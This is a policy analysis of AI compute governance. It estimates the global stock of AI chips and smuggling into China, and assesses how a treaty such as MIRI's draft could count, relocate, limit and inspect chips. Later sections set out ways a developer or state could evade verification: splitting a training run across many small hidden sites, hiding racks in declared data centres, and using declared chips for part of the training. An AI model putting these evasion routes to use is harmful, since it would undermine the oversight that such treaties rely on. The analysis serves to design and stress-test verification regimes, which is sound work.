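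### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, counts chips in H100-equivalents. A chip that can perform twice as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100 counts as two. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Because installation takes time, only 12 to 16 million of these were running, so a census of working data centres would have missed the other 20% to 40%.

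Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Sales in late 2025 suggest it started at about 12 million, which would make it roughly 32 million by mid-2026. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, instead counts physical chips. It gives about 20 million in August 2026 and forecasts 200 million by the end of 2028, assuming that the number doubles every nine months. That forecast may be too high, because Epoch's nine-month doubling is for the computing power sold each quarter, and part of that growth comes from faster chips.

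Voronoi's *Ranked* gives these shipments for the last quarter of 2025:

| Maker | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 2,960,000 | 66% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

Google's share has probably risen since. Its supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second.

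Ownership is also concentrated, which would make a census easier. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

Nobody knows exactly how long the chips last. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives only "several years" and notes that the exact figures are controversial. Its totals include retired chips, on the grounds that sales have grown so fast that the oldest chips hardly affect the totals.

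### Smuggled and Chinese-made chips

Estimates for China are less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two. One adds up imports, domestic production, smuggled chips and rented Western cloud services, for a total of 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other starts from the work Chinese companies seem to be doing and arrives at 2.8 million. The two analysts worked separately, but the second analyst admits that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI systems as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure.

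Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's total and a third of China's. Epoch approached it from two sides:

- *Chips leaving the supply chain.* Indictments and press investigations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowers this figure for chips that may never have reached China and raises it for smuggling that nobody noticed. The result is about 530,000.
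- *Chips on sale in China.* Epoch multiplies the number of dealers by their likely sales, which gives about 700,000.

The least well-supported number is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch assumes about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but anything from 10% to 80% would fit the evidence. Trade statistics also suggest large flows. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

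Chips smuggled into China evaded American export controls, and the Chinese government had little reason to look for them. If China joined a treaty, it would have to find and declare them. The smuggling therefore shows that sales records can miss chips, but it doesn't show how many would escape a search by both governments.

### Why restricting new chips isn't enough

Suppose that manufacturers restrict every new chip from mid-2026 onwards, that the world total doubles every year, and that no old chips wear out:

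| Years later | Total (millions of H100-equivalents) | Unrestricted | Unrestricted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 | All |
| 1 | 64 | 32 | One half |
| 2 | 128 | 32 | One quarter |
| 3 | 256 | 32 | One eighth |

At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the unrestricted share would fall to about 6% in three years. But a treaty that stopped large training runs might also reduce demand for chips. If chipmakers added only 16 million H100-equivalents a year, the share would still be 40% after three years.

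The 32 million unrestricted H100-equivalents remain in every case. To see what they could train, take the average speed per chip in the DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 runs, 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. In 90 days, one H100 then performs

3.9 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3 × 10²¹ operations.

| Run | Operations | H100-equivalents for a 90-day run | Runs the whole stock could do at once |
|---|---|---|---|
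| Ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 330 | 97,000 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12,500 | 2,600 |
| New frontier model (Lucid Computing's example) | 10²⁷ | 330,000 | 97 |

These figures are rough. The assumed speed is only about a fifth of the H100's rated 8-bit speed, so a more efficient developer would need fewer chips. But the method may also underestimate the number of chips needed. It implies that 1 million H100-equivalents could train about 140 models on the scale of GPT-4 at once, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* suggests "dozens".

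### Adding limits to existing machines

For chips in known data centres, capping each group's uplink is the most practical remedy because it requires no change to the chips. At the earlier estimate of $5,900 per group of 72 chips, equipment for 20 million chips would cost about $1.6 billion. AI companies are spending close to $1 trillion a year on chips and data centres, so the price is no obstacle.

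Inspections would be harder to organise. If two inspectors need half an hour for every four chips, opening all the servers once would take 5 million person-hours, or about 2,500 person-years. Older servers with eight GPUs each would reduce the total somewhat.

A firmware update from the manufacturer that makes each chip check a list of the chips it may link to would be cheaper still. But an owner could refuse to install it, as owners of gaming cards could with NVIDIA's mining limiter, and hidden chips would never receive it. Older chips also lack the physical protection that a lock needs to resist tampering by a state.

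Manufacturers might eventually be able to add that protection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a census based on manufacturers' sales records and government registers, after which owners would send some of the chips back to be fitted with secure hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a state cheating in secret, though weaker versions might be possible within months. They think a retrofit could then take one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. On these estimates, protecting the existing stock would take three to seven years in total. Waiting for new chips to replace the old ones would take longer, about four years after development.

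### Buying back old chips or waiting for them to fail

Governments could buy the chips and destroy them. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, buying the whole stock would cost $1 trillion, although newer chips are cheaper for the same computing power. Destroying all the chips would also end the lawful inference that a link limit is meant to protect.

A smaller buy-back makes more sense. Buying one per cent of the stock would cost about $10 billion, and a good price might persuade owners to sell chips they would otherwise hide. Inspectors would need to watch the chips being destroyed. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a broken or surplus chip counts as working until the treaty's technical body certifies its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission.

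Waiting for old chips to fail would take too long. Meta's later failure records, discussed above, suggest that about 3% of GPUs develop a fault each year. At that rate, about 86% of the old chips would still work after five years, even if nobody repaired any. Faults may become more common with age, but little public data exists on old AI chips.

Owners usually replace chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, and this could help an evader. According to a Russian news article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch rates NVIDIA's GB300 at eight times the inference capacity of an H200, but the GB300's advantage in 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller. A company that serves users has good reason to replace its H200s, while someone training a model in secret would lose less by using them and could buy them second-hand. A treaty would therefore have to track old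 chips after they left commercial service.

### MIRI's plan to move chips to monitored sites

Scher and colleagues don't think anyone can yet securely monitor existing chips remotely, so their draft treaty would move almost all AI chips to declared sites that inspectors can visit. Clusters anywhere else could have at most the computing power of 16 H100s. Chips in the same building count as one cluster even if no cable connects them, so three eight-GPU servers in one building would exceed the limit.

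The draft sets out this procedure:

1. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government finds all larger clusters and moves them to declared sites.
2. By the same deadline, it submits a register with the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
3. It gives at least 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and the technical body has to approve the move. Inspectors may watch.
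4. Other governments can check the results through site visits, documents and challenge inspections (inspections at places they suspect). Whistleblowers receive protection and rewards.

Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. An international agency does most of the checking in the version on the website If Anyone Builds It, while the November 2025 draft gives the United States and China more freedom to verify compliance independently.

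The 120-day deadline is very short for anything more than a count. Opening every server in that time would take about 7,600 inspectors at the pace assumed above. Scher and colleagues describe a staged alternative, in which owners of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have 10 days and those with more than 10,000 would have another 30. This would suit a small team of inspectors better, but they concede that it would give states more opportunities to hide chips.

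Large clusters would be easier to find than small ones. Scher and colleagues think sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their buildings and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The limit of 16 is therefore far below what anyone could reliably detect from outside. Enforcing it would depend on sales records, domestic police and people willing to report violations.

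### Is a limit of 16 H100s too strict?

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips to match their limits on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated 8-bit speed take about a week to reach 10²² operations, the level at which a training run needs approval, and two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴. Few private individuals own 16 H100s.

One commenter on the proposal objected that the limit was too low. The largest known runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take 16 H100s almost 2,000 years at half their 16-bit speed. If the aim is to keep such runs at least 50 years away, and better algorithms reduce the computation tenfold, then 64 H100s would be safe:

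5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10 ÷ (64 × 5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 50 years

One of the drafters replied that the treaty's ceiling is 10²⁴ operations, 500 times lower, and that developers now double training speed by using 8-bit numbers. By the drafters' method, 64 H100s would reach the ceiling in six months. Another commenter pointed out that such a small cluster couldn't hold a frontier model in memory.

The commenter and Scher and colleagues disagree about how high the ceiling should be. The commenter argues that because current frontier models haven't caused a catastrophe, a treaty needn't prevent much smaller models. Scher and colleagues want a margin in case algorithms improve. Their caution seems justified, since a tenfold improvement over 50 years is a very low assumption for a young field. But a higher ceiling would allow a higher cluster limit, which would be easier to enforce.

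The limit may also be too loose. In Rahman's simulation, described earlier, seven clusters just under the limit could match DeepSeek-V3's training run, which is larger than the ceiling allows. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to be lowered to eight H100s.

### An exemption for consumer graphics cards

Gaming cards are a special case because millions of people own them. Aarne and Petrie would exempt them, although they acknowledge that the best ones aren't dramatically less powerful than data-centre GPUs and may offer better value for AI. A recall would be impractical, and they don't expect any single buyer could collect enough cards for a powerful cluster without attracting attention. Inspectors could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards went to ordinary customers. Aarne and Petrie also suggest a small tax on features such as fast networking, so that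 most cards on the market would be hard to combine.

They consider it unlikely that anyone will ever train a model close to the state of the art on large numbers of home computers. The Pluralis-8B run, which used 330 machines with mostly consumer GPUs, is a useful test of that claim. It took about

6 × 8.6 × 10⁹ parameters × 5 × 10¹¹ tokens ≈ 2.6 × 10²² operations.

That is more than twice the level at which MIRI's draft would require approval, but only about 1/40,000 of a frontier run. The exemption therefore looks safe for a treaty about frontier models, though consumer cards would be a gap under MIRI's much lower limits.

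### Manufacturers outside the treaty

A country that makes its own chips could refuse to restrict them. Aarne and Petrie point out that no technical mechanism could prevent this, so governments would have to keep renegotiating which chips need protection. For now there are few such manufacturers, and Huawei is the most important. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken NVIDIA as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper.

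Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026, and perhaps around 1% in 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. That could still be a lot of chips. If NVIDIA sells about 20 million H100-equivalents in 2026, as its recent share and growth roughly imply, 4% would be 800,000, enough for two frontier runs at a time. If NVIDIA's sales then grew 2.5-fold a year, 1% in 2028 would be about 1.25 million, so Huawei's output would grow even as it fell further behind NVIDIA.

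A register of finished chips could also miss stockpiled parts. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei stored restricted memory and dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside chips) before export controls took effect. It also reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's AI chips, produced more than three million advanced dies for Chinese firms, sometimes in breach of American rules. Governments would have to count these parts and watch the factories that assemble them.

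### Hidden chips alongside restricted ones

As long as the lock works, unrestricted chips would be of little use for relaying data between fixed sets, because restricted chips would exchange data with them only at the low rate allowed outside their set.

A hidden cluster could instead do the part of the work that restricted chips can't. In Kimi K2's reinforcement learning, generating attempts took 87% of the time. Declared groups could do that part while appearing to provide ordinary service, so the hidden cluster would need only enough computing power for the other 13%. However, the declared groups would have to load each new version of the model, so requiring them to load only registered models would make this division of work much harder.

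Declared data centres are also good places to hide undeclared racks. A building with 200,000 registered chips already has a large power supply and regular deliveries, and another 4,000 chips would increase its power use by only about 2%. Aarne and Petrie therefore want random inspections of data centres to look for unregistered clusters as well as check the registered chips.

A separate cluster would need about 330,000 H100-equivalents to finish a frontier training run in three months, and a single site of that size would be hard to hide. The owner could divide the chips among 33 sites of 10,000 each and use low-communication training between them. Each site would then be near the smallest size that Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find. But every extra site needs staff and electricity, and one informant could expose the whole project.

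### What share of undeclared chips could a treaty tolerate?

The answer depends on the size of run the treaty has to prevent and how long it has to hold. Suppose that a secret run of 10²⁷ operations must take at least a year. One H100 performs about 1.23 × 10²² operations in that time, so the undeclared share of the stock can't exceed

10²⁷ ÷ (1.23 × 10²² × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 0.25%,

or about 81,000 H100-equivalents. This assumes that one developer controls all the undeclared chips and can use them together efficiently, so a treaty could tolerate more if they were scattered among many owners. Even so, 0.25% is demanding. Epoch's central estimate of the chips smuggled into China is twelve times as large a share.

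For MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, the same calculation allows only 81 undeclared H100s worldwide, and no census could be that accurate. A treaty with such a low ceiling would have to rely heavily on informants, intelligence services and limits on research, all of which MIRI's draft includes.

Aarne and Petrie are less worried about a small hidden stock. They expect developers with more computing power to stay ahead of those with less, and to use their better models to defend against the others. That argument depends on lawful developers continuing to advance under supervision, so it fails under a treaty that halts development, when a hidden cluster can catch up. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. At the speed assumed here, about 8,000 hidden H100s, or 0.025% of today's stock, could complete a frontier training run in ten years.
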